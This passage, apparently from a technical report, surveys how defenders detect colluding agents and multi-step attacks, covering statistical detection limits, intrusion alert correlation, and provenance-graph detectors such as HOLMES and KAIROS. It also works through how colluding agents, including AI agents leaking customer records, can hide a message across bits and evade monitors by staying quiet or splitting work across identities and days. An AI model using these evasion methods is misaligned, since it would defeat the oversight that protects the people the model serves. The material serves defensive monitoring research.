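| 10 | 0.75 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

For 36 colluders the boundary is a shift of about 1.43, so 0.5 is much too weak.

These results describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, and they are too optimistic at 10,000 agents. A shift of 2 is well above the boundary, but we saw that it produces an excess of at most 1.6 standard deviations, half the cutoff of 3.2. At a shift of 2.5 the excess reaches about 4, so higher criticism would probably start to work around that shift.

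The conclusion about 0.5 doesn't depend on the asymptotics, though. *Detection of Correlations* (Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2012) uses a standard inequality that limits how well any test can do at a given sample size. For 36 colluders with a shift of 0.5 among 10,000 agents, the inequality implies that the false positive rate and the miss rate sum to at least 0.90. Any test that flags 5% of harmless populations can therefore detect the colluders at most 15% of the time.

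The model assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which real scores won't do exactly. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) derives boundaries for much more general distributions and shows that higher criticism still reaches them under mild conditions. It also reviews a case in which the colluders' scores have a different spread. In the example, the boundary falls from 1.43 to 1.01 if the variance of those scores is 1.5 instead of 1, and rises to 1.75 if the variance is 0.5. A group whose members all behave alike is harder to find this way because it produces fewer extreme scores.

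A more serious practical problem is that the defender has to know the distribution of harmless scores very accurately. Donoho and Jin's review tests whether any of 3,571 genes behaved differently in two types of leukemia. The p-value for the whole set was about 0.00005 when they assumed a normal distribution, but about 0.01 when they estimated chance results by shuffling the actual data. Both indicate a real effect, but a defender who ran such a test every hour would get very different numbers of false alarms from the two methods.

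### When every agent looks normal

A colluding agent's score may not shift at all. Suppose two agents want to pass on a message, either 0 for "wait" or 1 for "attack". The first agent flips a fair coin and posts the result as a bit. The second agent posts the same bit if the message is 0 and the opposite bit if it is 1.

| Message | First bit | Second bit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (wait) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
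| 0 (wait) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 (attack) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 (attack) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each bit on its own is a fair coin flip whatever the message is, so a monitor that sees only one bit flags "attack" exactly as often as it flags "wait". Its recall equals its false positive rate, and a more intelligent monitor can't change this, because the bit contains no information about the message. The Chair–Varshney rule gives each such monitor's report a weight of ln 1 = 0, so the combined score is also zero, even though anyone who sees both bits can read the message with certainty.

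The rule fails here because the bits aren't independent for a given message. If the center received the bits themselves and knew how they were related, Kam, Zhu and Gray's version would work, since the correlation is +1 when the message is "wait" and −1 when it is "attack".

Checking pairs isn't always enough either. With three agents, the first two can each post a bit chosen by an independent coin flip, and the third can choose its bit so that the total number of ones is even for "wait" and odd for "attack". Any two of the three bits then look like independent coin flips. The same method works for any number of agents, and a monitor that misses one agent's bit can't distinguish "wait" from "attack" using the remaining bits.

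Real plans are rarely this clean, because the steps of an attack have to accomplish something and often leave traces.

### Detecting correlations

Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi studied a less extreme version of this problem. Each of *n* agents has one score, and every score taken alone follows the standard normal distribution, whether or not the agent is colluding. Harmless scores are independent. The scores of *k* colluding agents have a correlation of ρ with one another, as they would if each were a mixture of something shared and something individual:

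score = √ρ × (shared part) + √(1 − ρ) × (individual part).

The shared part of the colluders' scores might come from a common set of instructions, for example. It can be positive or negative, so their scores aren't high on average, but they tend to be high or low together.

If the defender knows which *k* agents to check, Arias-Castro and colleagues show that reliable detection requires *k*ρ to grow without limit. If *k*ρ shrinks toward zero, no test does better than chance. Most of the evidence for a weak correlation is in the size of the sum. For 36 agents with a correlation of 0.1, the sum has a standard deviation of 12.7, compared with 6 if the agents were independent. A test that flags unusually large sums in either direction, with a 5% false positive rate, detects the group 36% of the time. It misses the rest because the shared part of the signal is often close to zero. A larger group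 or a stronger correlation would raise the detection rate.

If the defender doesn't know which agents to check, detection depends on *k*²/*n*. When this ratio is large, the defender can check whether the squared sum of all *n* scores is too big. This test works if ρ*k*²/*n* grows without limit. In the example, *k*²/*n* is only 0.13. Even if the 36 agents had identical scores, the variance of the total would be just 13% higher than normal, and the defender can't detect that from a single observation.

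When *k*²/*n* is small, only a correlation very close to 1 is detectable from one observation of each agent. The paper's bound for finite samples implies that with 36 colluders among 10,000 agents, the two error rates of any test add up to at least 0.3 for every correlation up to 0.96. The correlation actually needed is probably much closer to 1. The paper's test for this case divides the range of scores into narrow bins and looks for one that contains too many agents. At a correlation of 0.99, about 25 of the colluders would have scores within 0.1 of their shared value. If that value is near zero, about 800 harmless agents would also have scores in that range, and the extra 25 would be hard to distinguish from random variation. At 0.99999, the same 25 colluders would share a much narrower interval with only about 25 harmless agents, so they would stand out.

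Searching for the most correlated group doesn't avoid this problem. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that this search, called the generalized likelihood ratio test, can fail for correlations below 0.6 even where squaring the total would succeed. As with the search for the highest sum, there are so many possible groups that some harmless ones look more suspicious than the misbehaving one.

### What structure and repeated observations add

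A defender who knows something about which groups are plausible can do much better. Suppose the 10,000 agents are divided into 277 teams of 36, with a few left over, and the colluders with a shift of 0.5 are all on one team. The center can add up each team's scores and flag any sum more than 3 standard deviations above normal. This would catch the colluders half the time, with an average of 0.4 false alarms across all the teams. Without the list of teams, no test could find them reliably.

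The same holds for correlations. If the agents have a natural order, such as creation time, and the colluders are adjacent in that order, there are only 10,000 possible groups. The required correlation then falls from nearly 1 to something on the order of ln(*n*/*k*)/*k*, which is about 0.16 in the example. This figure is rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors.

Networks provide another kind of structure. In *Detecting a Path of Correlations in a Network*, Arias-Castro, Lugosi and Verzelen (2015) studied correlations along a path of neighboring nodes. They suggest this could model an attack on a computer network. An intruder moving from one machine to the next might leave such a path. On grids with three or more dimensions, they found that a fixed correlation below 1 is enough to detect a sufficiently long path, even if the defender doesn't know where it starts. Below a second,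 lower level, no test works. Their test looks for a path on which most neighbors have similar scores, but finding the best path is computationally hard, so a working system would have to approximate it.

Repeated observations also help, especially when each agent is only slightly suspicious. Averaging *m* independent scores from the same agent reduces the noise, which has the effect of multiplying the shift by √*m*. After 25 sessions, a shift of 0.5 becomes 2.5, and higher criticism has a reasonable chance of detecting the 36 agents among 10,000. After 100 sessions, the shift becomes 5, and the monitor could catch most of them individually with its original threshold of 3. But this works only if the monitor's errors are independent from session to session. If an honest security tester gets a high score every day for the same reason, averaging makes that agent look increasingly suspicious.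 The defender may also never collect 25 sessions from an attacker who abandons accounts after an hour.

*Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample* (Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2015) shows that correlations become abruptly easier to detect when the number of observations per agent reaches the order of ln *n*. With far fewer observations, detection is about as hard as with one per agent. With a large enough multiple of ln *n*, the defender can detect even a group of two, and the correlation no longer has to be near 1.

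A variation on the two bits shows why the logarithm appears. Suppose 10,000 agents each post a random bit every minute, and two of them always post the same bit. After one minute, about half of the 50 million pairs match. Each further minute eliminates about half of the remaining harmless pairs, and after 26 minutes the defender expects fewer than one to survive, while the colluding pair still matches. Doubling the number of agents would add only about two minutes.

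A computer can easily check 50 million pairs, but it can't check every group of 36. Arias-Castro and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that the general search is fundamentally hard. They give a faster test that performs nearly as well in some cases, including one where the correlation is constant, the number of observations is around ln *n* and the group is smaller than about √*n*.

These correlation results all assume that harmless agents are independent, which is their least realistic assumption for a company or an AI service. Agents that work on the same project have correlated scores, as do customers who use the same software, and a test for correlation will find these harmless groups before it finds a small group of colluders. More observations make the problem worse, because they reveal weaker harmless correlations. A defender therefore needs a record of which agents have an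 ordinary reason to act alike, so that the test can look for correlations that those reasons don't explain.

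## Alert correlation in intrusion detection

Most large companies run several intrusion detection systems, often from different vendors. One may monitor network traffic while another monitors a single computer or application, and each issues its own alerts. *Alert correlation* groups and orders these alerts so that an analyst sees all the alerts from one attack together.

Researchers have worked on detecting multi-step attacks since about 2000. *A Systematic Survey on Multi-step Attack Detection* (Navarro, Deruyver and Parrend, 2018) found 119 methods in 181 publications. It defines a multi-step attack as at least two distinct actions, by one or more attackers, with a single objective inside a network. Scanning a server, breaking in and copying a database fits this definition, but flooding a website with the same request from a thousand machines doesn't, because the actions aren't distinct.

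### A pipeline with ten components

Valeur, Vigna and colleagues (2004), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation*, divided correlation into ten components and measured most of them separately. Their running example is an attack on a Linux computer running the Apache web server, in which four sensors issue seven alerts.

| Alert | Time (seconds) | Sensor | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
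| 1 | 12.0 | Network sensor 1 | Attack on Microsoft's web server software |
| 2 | 10.1–14.8 | Network sensor 2 | "Scanning" |
| 3 | 10.0–15.0 | Network sensor 1 | "Portscan" |
| 4 | 22.0 | Network sensor 1 | Attack on Apache |
| 5 | 22.1 | Monitor of Apache's log | Bad request |
| 6 | 24.6 | Monitor on the computer | Attempt to gain administrator rights |
| 7 | 24.7 | Monitor on the computer | Attempt to gain administrator rights |

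*Normalization* translates the alerts into one format and gives alerts 2 and 3 the same name. *Preprocessing* fills in missing times, sources and targets, and labels each alert by type, such as reconnaissance or break-in. Neither component removes any alerts, but later components depend on both. On one dataset, the system found six multi-step attacks with the labels and none without them.

*Fusion* merges reports of the same event from different sensors if they agree on every shared field and are at most two seconds apart. This joins alerts 2 and 3. *Verification* then checks whether each attack could have worked, in this case by running a vulnerability scanner against the target. The system sets aside alert 1 because it came from an unrelated worm that attacks Microsoft's software, which the target doesn't run.

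*Thread reconstruction* joins alerts with the same source and target that occur within 120 seconds of each other, as when an attacker keeps retrying. It adds alert 4 to the scan and joins alerts 6 and 7. *Session reconstruction* connects network alerts to alerts from the computer itself. This is harder because network sensors record addresses and ports, while monitors on the computer record programs and users. The system keeps a list of which program listens on which port, and uses it to connect alert 5 to the attack on Apache. *Focus recognition* looks for one machine attacking many or many attacking one, and finds neither here.

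*Multi-step correlation* compares the groups with expert-written patterns. In one of the two that Valeur and colleagues wrote, an attacker scans a machine, breaks in and gains more privileges. In the other, called island hopping, the victim of one attack becomes the source of the next. The remaining six alerts fit the first pattern, so the system merges them into one report. *Impact analysis* checks whether other services that depend on the target have failed, and *prioritization* ranks the report by how important the target is. The analyst receives one high-priority report instead of seven alerts.

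The patterns expire if no related alert arrives for 20 minutes. This limits chance matches, but if an attacker broke in and waited an hour before the next step, the two steps would appear as separate incidents. Navarro and colleagues note that the stages of real attacks can be months apart.

### What the pipeline removed

The effect of each component varied greatly among the seven datasets. The alert counts below come from course notes with the same title as the paper, *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation*.

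| Dataset | Contents | Alerts | Selected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT 1999 | Two weeks of separate attacks on a test network | 41,760 | No multi-step attacks found, and probably none present |
| MIT 2000 | Three hours of staged multi-step attacks | 36,635 | Six multi-step attacks found |
| DARPA validation, 2002 | Two days of attacks with public tools on a 59-machine network | 215,190 | Results consistent with the description of the attacks |
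| Defcon 9 | Two days of a hacking contest | 6,378,096 | Fusion removed 28% of alerts |
| Rome | Four months on a live Air Force network, with no known successful attack | 5,299,390 | No multi-step attacks found; scan alerts lacked target addresses |
| Honeypot | Ten days on two decoy machines exposed to the internet | 260,120 | Verification marked about 97% of alerts as failed attacks |
| Treasure Hunt | Four hours of a student contest to rob a simulated payroll system | 2,811,169 | Thread reconstruction removed 99% of alerts |

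Fusion did well at Defcon because two sensors monitored most of the traffic. The 99% reduction was possible because the students' programs guessed passwords repeatedly, producing huge numbers of nearly identical alerts. A carefully divided plan wouldn't produce such repetition. Multi-step correlation, the component most relevant to such plans, removed very few alerts but made the remaining ones much easier to understand.

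Shortening the alert queue also doesn't guarantee that alerts are grouped correctly. None of the datasets listed which alerts belonged together, so Valeur and colleagues checked the groups by hand. Some outside evidence comes from DARPA's 2002 comparison of five correlators, in which an earlier version of their system ranked among the best and cut the number of alerts about a hundredfold.

In *Reducing the Correlation Processing Time by Using a Novel Intrusion Alert Correlation*, Elshoush later ran the same design on a small test network that produced 77 alerts. The design removed 94.8% of them, and a version that discarded low-priority alerts earlier removed 96.1%. Elshoush's version also deletes every alert that doesn't match another, on the theory that false alerts are random and real ones come in groups. That seems dangerous for detecting misbehavior split across agents, which may raise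 only one alert. Valeur and colleagues had already objected that nobody had shown that real attacks usually raise more than one alert.

### Grouping alerts by similarity

Thread reconstruction requires sources and targets to match exactly. Valdes and Skinner allow partial matches. Their system compares each new alert with existing groups on every feature they share, such as source address, target, type of attack and time. For feature *j*, it calculates a similarity *S*ⱼ between 0 and 1. It also assigns a weight *E*ⱼ, which is how strongly that feature should match if the alerts are related. The overall similarity is the weighted average

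Σ *E*ⱼ*S*ⱼ / Σ *E*ⱼ.

The alert joins the most similar group if the result is above a threshold. Otherwise it starts a new group.

Suppose a group of alerts includes a scan of a file server, and two hours later a sensor reports a break-in on that server from a neighboring address. Valdes and Skinner reduce the similarity for time to 0.5 after one hour. The other values in this example are made up.

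| Feature | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Target | 1 | 1 |
| Type of attack | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Time | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The average is 0.82, so with a threshold of 0.7 the system groups the break-in with the scan. If the break-in came from an unrelated address, the source similarity would be 0 and the average would fall to 0.58, below the threshold. The defender could reduce the weight of the source address to 0.1, which would bring the average back up to 0.78. But the system would then also group attacks by two unrelated attackers on the same server.

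Valdes and Skinner give the source address little weight for kinds of attack in which attackers usually fake it. They can also set a minimum similarity for any feature, and alerts that fall below it don't match, however similar their other features are.

Correlating alerts by similarity doesn't require a full description of each attack, so it can group alerts from attacks nobody has seen before. But the steps of a divided plan may have different sources, targets and types, leaving little similarity to find.

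### Matching consequences to prerequisites

In 2002, Ning, Cui and Reeves proposed a method that can link attack steps even if they look nothing alike. For each type of alert, an expert specifies what the attacker needs beforehand (the prerequisites) and what the attacker gains if the step succeeds (the consequences). The system links an alert to a later one if a consequence of the first supplies a prerequisite of the second.

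Here are four alerts from three machines:

| Alert | Machine | Report | Prerequisite | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at 10:02 | Web server | Scan | Can reach the web server | Knows of a flaw in the web server |
| 2, at 10:05 | Web server | Attack on the flaw | Knows of a flaw in the web server | Controls the web server |
| 3, at 10:20 | File server | Odd login from the web server | Controls the web server | Controls the file server |
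| 4, at 10:40 | Database | Large export to the file server | Controls the file server | Has the customer records |

When alert 2 arrives, the system searches the consequences of earlier alerts for knowledge of a flaw in the web server. It finds this among the consequences of alert 1 and draws an arrow from 1 to 2. Alert 3 requires control of the web server, which is a consequence of alert 2, and alert 4 requires control of the file server, which is a consequence of alert 3. The system therefore links the alerts in the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, even though the first and last share no address.

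An arrow means only that one step could have made the next one possible. Two different people could have caused the alerts, or the export could be an ordinary backup.

The method also relies on accurate clocks. If the file server's clock were 20 minutes slow, it would record the login at 10:00, before the attack on the web server, and the system would not link the two. Serrano's *Integrating Alerts from Multiple Homogeneous Intrusion Detection Systems* relaxes the time requirement for alerts from different systems. This recovers such links but can also accept some in which the supposed cause happened after its effect.

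### When a step raises no alert

Suppose the attacker logs in to the file server with a stolen password and the sensor doesn't flag the login, so alert 3 is missing. Alert 4 still requires control of the file server, but no earlier alert indicates that the attacker gained it. The system therefore produces the chain 1 → 2 and leaves alert 4 by itself. If it deletes unmatched alerts, it loses its only report of the theft.

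Researchers have tried to fill these gaps by guessing the missing step. The system first looks for fragments that might belong together, perhaps because they are close in time or involve related machines. It then searches its list of attack types for one that the first fragment would make possible and that would in turn make the second possible. A login from the web server to the file server would fit. The login must have happened between 10:05 and 10:40, so the system can check the file server's raw log for that period.

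This check can easily succeed by chance. If a harmless program logs in from the web server to the file server twice an hour on average, at random times, the chance of at least one such login in those 35 minutes is 69%. The system would then have a complete chain whether or not the export was part of an attack. Allowing two missing steps in a row makes chance matches more likely. If each step could have ten possible successors, the system has a hundred pairs to try, and some will probably fit.

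False chains also arise without any guessing. If the attack on the web server failed, the attacker never controlled the server, but a system that treats the attack as successful will still link alert 2 to whatever comes next. Valeur and colleagues warn that this can produce attack scenarios that never happened, so their pipeline verifies alerts before linking them. They also criticize attempts to generate linking rules automatically, because these rules may link alerts that are similar only by chance.

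Language models could search for some attacks that a fixed list doesn't cover. ExCyTIn-Bench (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents investigate cyberattacks. Its questions are based on investigation graphs, and the agent has to follow evidence through several alerts and logs to answer them. An agent with access to raw logs might find a login that no expert thought to list. It could also give a convincing explanation that connects unrelated events, so it would still need to be tested for how often it links harmless ones.

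### Attack graphs and learned sequences

An *attack graph* limits the guesses to steps that are possible on the company's own network. Software builds the graph by combining a list of each machine's known vulnerabilities with the firewall rules that determine which machines can connect. Each node is a possible attack on a particular machine, with arrows to the further attacks it would make possible.

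One way to correlate alerts with such a graph is to match each alert to a node and measure the distance to the next alert's node as the number of arrows on the shortest path. If the sensors caught every step, each distance would be 1. If the login in the example raised no alert, the distance between alerts 2 and 4 would be 2. The system could still join them and show the analyst which step the sensors probably missed. If the graph had no path from the web server to the database, the system would reject the link.

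This should remove many false chains, but only if the graph is complete. A graph built from software flaws has no arrow for a stolen password unless someone adds it, so it might rule out the real attack in the example. It can also go out of date when someone installs a program or changes a firewall rule. Navarro and colleagues point out that defenders can never assume they have a complete library of attack plans.

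Other systems learn from past sequences of alerts, so nobody has to write down every step. Roelofs, Barbaro and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Harmony in the Noise*, describe one called DeepCASE, whose developers include Vigna and Kruegel from the 2004 pipeline. It works roughly as follows:

1. A neural network reads the events before each alert and learns which of them are relevant.
2. The system compares the resulting sequence with those that analysts have already labeled.
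3. If it is similar enough to a labeled sequence, the analysts don't need to investigate it again.
4. If it is new, the system asks an analyst to label it.

As Roelofs and colleagues point out, this reduces the analysts' workload but doesn't try to detect attacks. A human still has to recognize any new kind of plan.

### The Ulster and Delft studies

*Alert correlation for intelligent threat detection and response* (2025), a study from Ulster University that BT helped to fund, describes an engine that merges similar alerts, builds attack graphs from a table of similarities between them and adds data from outside services. These graphs record observed alerts, unlike the graphs of possible attacks above. The engine reduced 10,063 alerts a day to 586 merged alerts, then to 48 graphs, of which it marked 20 as suspicious. An analyst who read only the suspicious graphs would have about 500 times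 fewer items to read, though each graph probably takes longer than an alert.

The engine had a precision of 96.65% and a recall of 87.04% on malicious traffic in ZeekData24, a collection of labeled network records from a practice network at the University of West Florida. The study's abstract doesn't mention any attacks designed to avoid alerts, so the recall figure is weak evidence of how well the engine would detect them.

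Roelofs and colleagues, from ING Bank and Delft University of Technology, tested a correlation system in a company with more than 50,000 employees. It collected alerts from four very different security products and records of employees' web traffic. The system combined each employee's alerts for one day into a single case, described the case with 32 numbers, and used a machine-learning model to decide whether the case was an attack.

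The model achieved a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.998, where 1 means its verdicts agree perfectly with the truth and 0 means they are no better than guessing. It caught all 592 attacks in the validation data and raised two false alarms among 11,123 harmless cases. The best hand-written scoring rule caught 259 of the attacks.

However, nearly all of these attacks were artificial. The bank's *red team*, employees who attack the company to test its defenses, had supplied only 12 real examples. Software then blended these to generate thousands more, and the researchers divided the data into training and validation sets only afterward. Only two or three of the 592 attacks could have been real, and the rest were mixtures of examples the model had largely seen in training. The 0.998 therefore shows mainly that the model could recognize variations on 12 known cases.

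A separate test on a later month used only real data. It contained 30,769 harmless cases and four attack cases, which were four consecutive days of one red-team exercise on a single workstation. The system missed the first two days, when the red team deliberately kept quiet while exploring and triggered three alerts on one day and two on the other. It caught the third and fourth days, when the team was noisier.

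Roelofs and colleagues consider this a good result because the team didn't break in until the third day. Catching an intruder on the day of the break-in could well be useful in practice, since it may prevent most of the damage. But one exercise can't show how often the system would catch intruders that early, and the system did worst when the attackers were trying to avoid alerts. The bank has since put the system into regular use, and it produces two or three alerts a day.

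The way the system groups alerts creates another weakness. Combining four products helps with an attack divided across systems but does little against one divided across identities. If an attacker spread the work over ten employees' accounts, the system would judge ten separate cases, each with perhaps one or two alerts. Spreading the work over ten days would have a similar effect, although a few of the 32 numbers include totals from earlier days.

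### Plans that raise no alert

Few public datasets are suitable for testing how well correlation works against quiet attackers. The MIT data from 2000 is a partial exception, because in the second of its two scenarios the attacker looks up machines on the network's name server instead of scanning them all. In Elshoush's experiments, the two monitored parts of the network produced 54 and 71 medium- or high-priority alerts in this scenario, compared with 188 and 167 in the first. The quieter attack still produced plenty of alerts to correlate. Companies have more realistic data but rarely share it, and ING could not publish its own.

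All of these systems need at least one alert to start. Even the bank's model, which relies heavily on web traffic, has no case to evaluate on a day when an employee triggers no alerts. In the earlier example of three AI agents that together leaked customer records, no agent did anything that would raise an alert, so a correlator would have had no input.

The company could lower its thresholds so that every bulk read and upload generates a report. As we saw with the 36 colluding agents, a fusion center can use reports that are too weak to be worth a human reading. But prerequisite matching produces many false chains when there are large numbers of harmless reports. Suppose there are 1,000 false alerts a day, and any two have a one in 1,000 chance of matching as consequence and prerequisite. If matches are independent, about 41 chains of four alerts will appear by chance every day. With 10,000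 false alerts a day, more than 400,000 will.

The matching rules would therefore have to become much stricter as the alerts became more sensitive. A defender can make them stricter by requiring evidence that one step caused the next, such as a record that the uploaded file came from the database. Systems that trace causes through raw logs take this approach.

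## Tracing steps by cause with provenance graphs

A *provenance graph* links each process, file, message or agent to those it caused or influenced. It can connect two steps of an attack even if neither raised an alert. The major operating systems can already log the events needed to build one. *Orthrus* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web server that receives a request, reads a page from disk and sends the page back.

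The graph has a node for each process (a running program), file and network connection, and an edge for each event. In the version used here, each edge points in the direction information moves, so the edge for a read goes from the file to the process, and the edge for a write goes from the process to the file. When one process launches another, the edge goes from the first process to the new one.

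### Walking the graph backward and forward

Here is an invented log from one machine. A *shell* is a program that runs commands.

| Time | Event | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Web server receives data from address A | A → web server |
| 10:01 | Web server writes to its error log | web server → error log |
| 10:02 | Web server launches a shell | web server → shell |
| 10:03 | Shell reads the password file | password file → shell |
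| 10:04 | Shell writes a temporary file | shell → temporary file |
| 10:05 | Web server reads the temporary file | temporary file → web server |
| 10:06 | Web server sends data to address B | web server → B |
| 10:07 | Log viewer reads the error log | error log → log viewer |
| 10:08 | Editor changes the password file | editor → password file |

Suppose an investigator notices only the transfer to B. Tracing backward, the investigator finds that data had flowed into the web server from the temporary file and address A before 10:06. The temporary file came from the shell, which had read the password file. The editor isn't part of the trace, because it changed the password file after the shell had read it.

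The investigator can then trace forward from A to see what else the attacker may have affected. This finds the shell, the temporary file and B again, but also the error log and the log viewer. The log viewer is probably harmless. The web server and the shell are the only programs in both traces. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that mark a process as part of an attack only if it lies on both a forward trace from the cause and a backward trace from the damage.

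### HOLMES: matching events to the stages of an attack

An investigator needs a symptom to start from. HOLMES, which Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018), in *HOLMES*, describe, looks for one automatically:

1. It converts the logs of several machines into one provenance graph.
2. It compares each new event with rules for known attack techniques. Most rules describe one event and what must have come before it. For example, launching a shell counts only if information could have reached it from a process that already showed signs of a break-in.
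3. It links the matched events along the flow of information, which produces a much smaller graph.
4. It scores each linked group by how many stages of an attack it covers and how severe they are.

There are seven stages: breaking in, establishing a foothold, gaining privileges, exploring, moving to other machines, stealing or destroying data, and covering tracks. For each stage, HOLMES takes the most severe matched event and gives it a value of 2, 6, 8 or 10, or 1 if nothing matched. With *S*ᵢ for the value of stage *i*, the score is

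*S*₁^1.1 × *S*₂^1.2 × … × *S*₇^1.7.

In one test, a user visited a malicious website, which installed a program that explored the machine, sent out a secret file and deleted itself. This attack scored 10^1.1 × 6^1.2 × 8^1.4 × 8^1.6 × 6^1.7, or about 1.16 million. A process that has only read data from an unknown address scores 2.1.

The logarithm of the product is a weighted sum, much like the one in the Chair–Varshney rule. But the weights are settings an administrator can change, not values derived from measured error rates.

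Milajerdi and colleagues tested HOLMES on nine attacks that a professional red team staged for the US military research agency DARPA. The attacks made up less than 0.001% of 20 days of logs from seven machines. The lowest-scoring attack got 608 and the highest-scoring harmless group got 338, so any threshold between those scores would have separated every attack from every harmless group. They found this range using the same nine attacks, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new attacks would be.

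A two-week live test was stricter because the researchers fixed the settings without knowing what the red team would do. They saw no missed attacks but some false alarms when administrators logged in from unfamiliar addresses. The threshold was 1,378, so HOLMES would have missed an attack like the red team's incomplete one, which scored 608.

HOLMES can join steps that are weeks apart, whereas Valeur and colleagues' patterns expired after 20 minutes. But HOLMES's rules for the later stages mostly require a link to an earlier break-in. In the example of three AI agents that leaked customer records, nobody broke in, so HOLMES would probably have found nothing to score.

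### KAIROS: flagging improbable events

In *KAIROS*, Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2023) objected that hand-written rules will always lag behind new attacks. Their system learns what harmless activity looks like and looks for events that don't fit that pattern.

KAIROS distinguishes nine types of event, such as reading a file or launching a process. For each new event, a neural network assigns a probability to each type, based on the recent history of the two nodes involved and their neighbors. The event's error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the type that occurred. If a mail program usually reads files in a certain situation and does so again, *p* might be 0.9 and the error 0.1. If it launches a process instead, *p* might be 0.001 and the error 6.9.

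One improbable event isn't enough for an alert. KAIROS divides time into 15-minute windows and marks a node as suspicious if it meets two conditions:

- It took part in an event whose error was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's average.
- It was rare in harmless activity. Rarity is ln(*N* / (*N*ᵥ + 1)), where *N* is the number of windows and *N*ᵥ is how many of them contained the node. With a week of data, a new file scores 6.5 and a file present in half the windows scores 0.7.

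KAIROS then puts windows that share a suspicious node into a queue, even if days separate them. It averages the high errors within each window and multiplies the averages of all the windows in the queue, so averages of 3, 4 and 5 would give 60. If the product passes a threshold, KAIROS issues an alert and extracts the most suspicious clusters of events for an analyst to read.

One DARPA attack began with a flaw in Firefox. A few days later, the attacker injected code into a mail program and used it to scan the network. Only about 3,100 of 32.4 million events belonged to the attack. KAIROS reduced them to a graph of about 30 edges, which matched DARPA's description closely but not perfectly.

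Across seven DARPA datasets, KAIROS flagged all 59 windows that contained attack activity and 36 of 2,376 harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues argue that some of the 36 weren't false alarms, because they involved programs that the attacker had compromised earlier. Others came from harmless programs that were missing from the training data. Retraining on such false alarms removed them in one test, but retraining during an attack could also lead KAIROS to treat the attack as normal.

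A shared suspicious node is weaker evidence of a causal link than a path through the graph. For example, two unrelated users might run the same rare program, and KAIROS would put both time windows in one queue.

### Dependency explosion

Suppose a web server handles 1,000 requests without restarting, reading one input and writing one output for each. The log shows only that the same process did all this, so each output could depend on every earlier input. Tracing all the outputs backward gives about 500,000 possible links, of which 1,000 are real. The false links then spread to any program that reads those outputs. This problem, called *dependency explosion*, can make nearly everything on a machine appear to depend on everything else.

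One remedy is to divide a process into smaller units, such as the work on one request. Milajerdi and colleagues cite BEEP, ProTracer and MPI as systems that do this. In the example, output 700 would then depend only on input 700. But somebody has to analyze or modify each program to find where its units begin, and the graph needs 1,000 nodes for the server instead of one. If the server keeps something from request 3 in memory and uses it in request 700, the trace will miss that link unless the system tracks memory, which slows the machine down.

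HOLMES leaves programs unmodified and discards weak links. A link's value is the smallest number of separately launched programs an attacker would have to control for the whole path to be part of the attack. The shell in the log above has a value of 1, because the compromised web server launched it. The log viewer has a value of 2, because the attacker would need another way to take it over. In the tests, HOLMES accepted values up to 3. This limit separated attacks from harmless activity more clearly, but HOLMES would discard the last link of a plan that passed data through four separately launched programs.

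Analysts can also give priority to rare events, as KAIROS and an older investigation tool called PrioTracker do. This works well when an attacker installs unusual software, but badly when the steps are common, such as the bulk reads that the support agent in the earlier example performs most nights.

Storage limits how far back any of these methods can look. HOLMES uses less than 5 bytes per event, so a machine that logs 50 million events a day could need up to 250 megabytes a day. At that rate, the 150 gigabytes of memory in the test server would hold about a month of activity from 20 machines. Ordinary databases take more space. The largest DARPA dataset fills 276 gigabytes once loaded, according to Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*. A company that deletes old records to save space also deletes the links to the early steps of a slow attack.

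### What later evaluations found

By 2025, researchers had reported nearly perfect results for several learned detectors on DARPA's data. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight of these detectors, including KAIROS, in a single framework and concluded that none was ready for practical use. Results also varied a lot when they retrained the same system with the same settings.

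Much of the disagreement with earlier results comes from different definitions of a correct alert. In one DARPA dataset, CADETS E3, Jiang and colleagues found 68 nodes that were part of the attacks. Other researchers had counted 12,852 by including every node within two steps of an attack node, or 4,929 by including everything in the same batch of events. A detector can score well against such broad labels while flagging thousands of harmless files.

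*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) showed how large this effect can be. The detector ThreaTrace had a reported precision of 94% on CADETS, but only seven of its 994 alarms were on nodes that its own developers had labeled malicious. The scoring method credited it with 12,847 nodes because they were within two steps of an alarm.

The 2025 comparison also introduced a much simpler detector, Velox. It uses a small neural network to predict an event's type from the names of the two things involved, such as a file path and a command, without using the surrounding graph. Velox had the best results on five of seven DARPA datasets, which suggested that the elaborate graph models added little.

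That conclusion has only partly held up. Moon and colleagues found that the released code accidentally gave Velox some information about how many connections each node had. Correcting this made Velox worse on CADETS but had no clear effect on another dataset, THEIA. They also found that several papers reported results from whichever version of a detector saved during training did best on the test attacks. A defender couldn't choose a version this way in practice.

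They measured the difference with a score that is 1 when a detector finds every attack without false alarms and near 0 when it finds them only among many false alarms. When they used the final version instead, the corrected Velox's score on THEIA fell from 0.76 to 0.42, and the score of Orthrus, a graph-based detector that Jiang and colleagues developed, fell from 0.57 to 0.27. On CADETS, Orthrus scored higher than Velox, at 0.28 compared with 0.18.

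KAIROS looks much weaker under this kind of scoring. The table compares Cheng and colleagues' results with those of Moon and colleagues, who used the same 0-to-1 score. The last column is the average number of top-ranked nodes an analyst would have to check to find at least one from every attack.

| Dataset | Attack windows flagged, 2023 | Harmless windows flagged, 2023 | Score, 2026 | Nodes to check, 2026 |
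|---|---|---|---|---|
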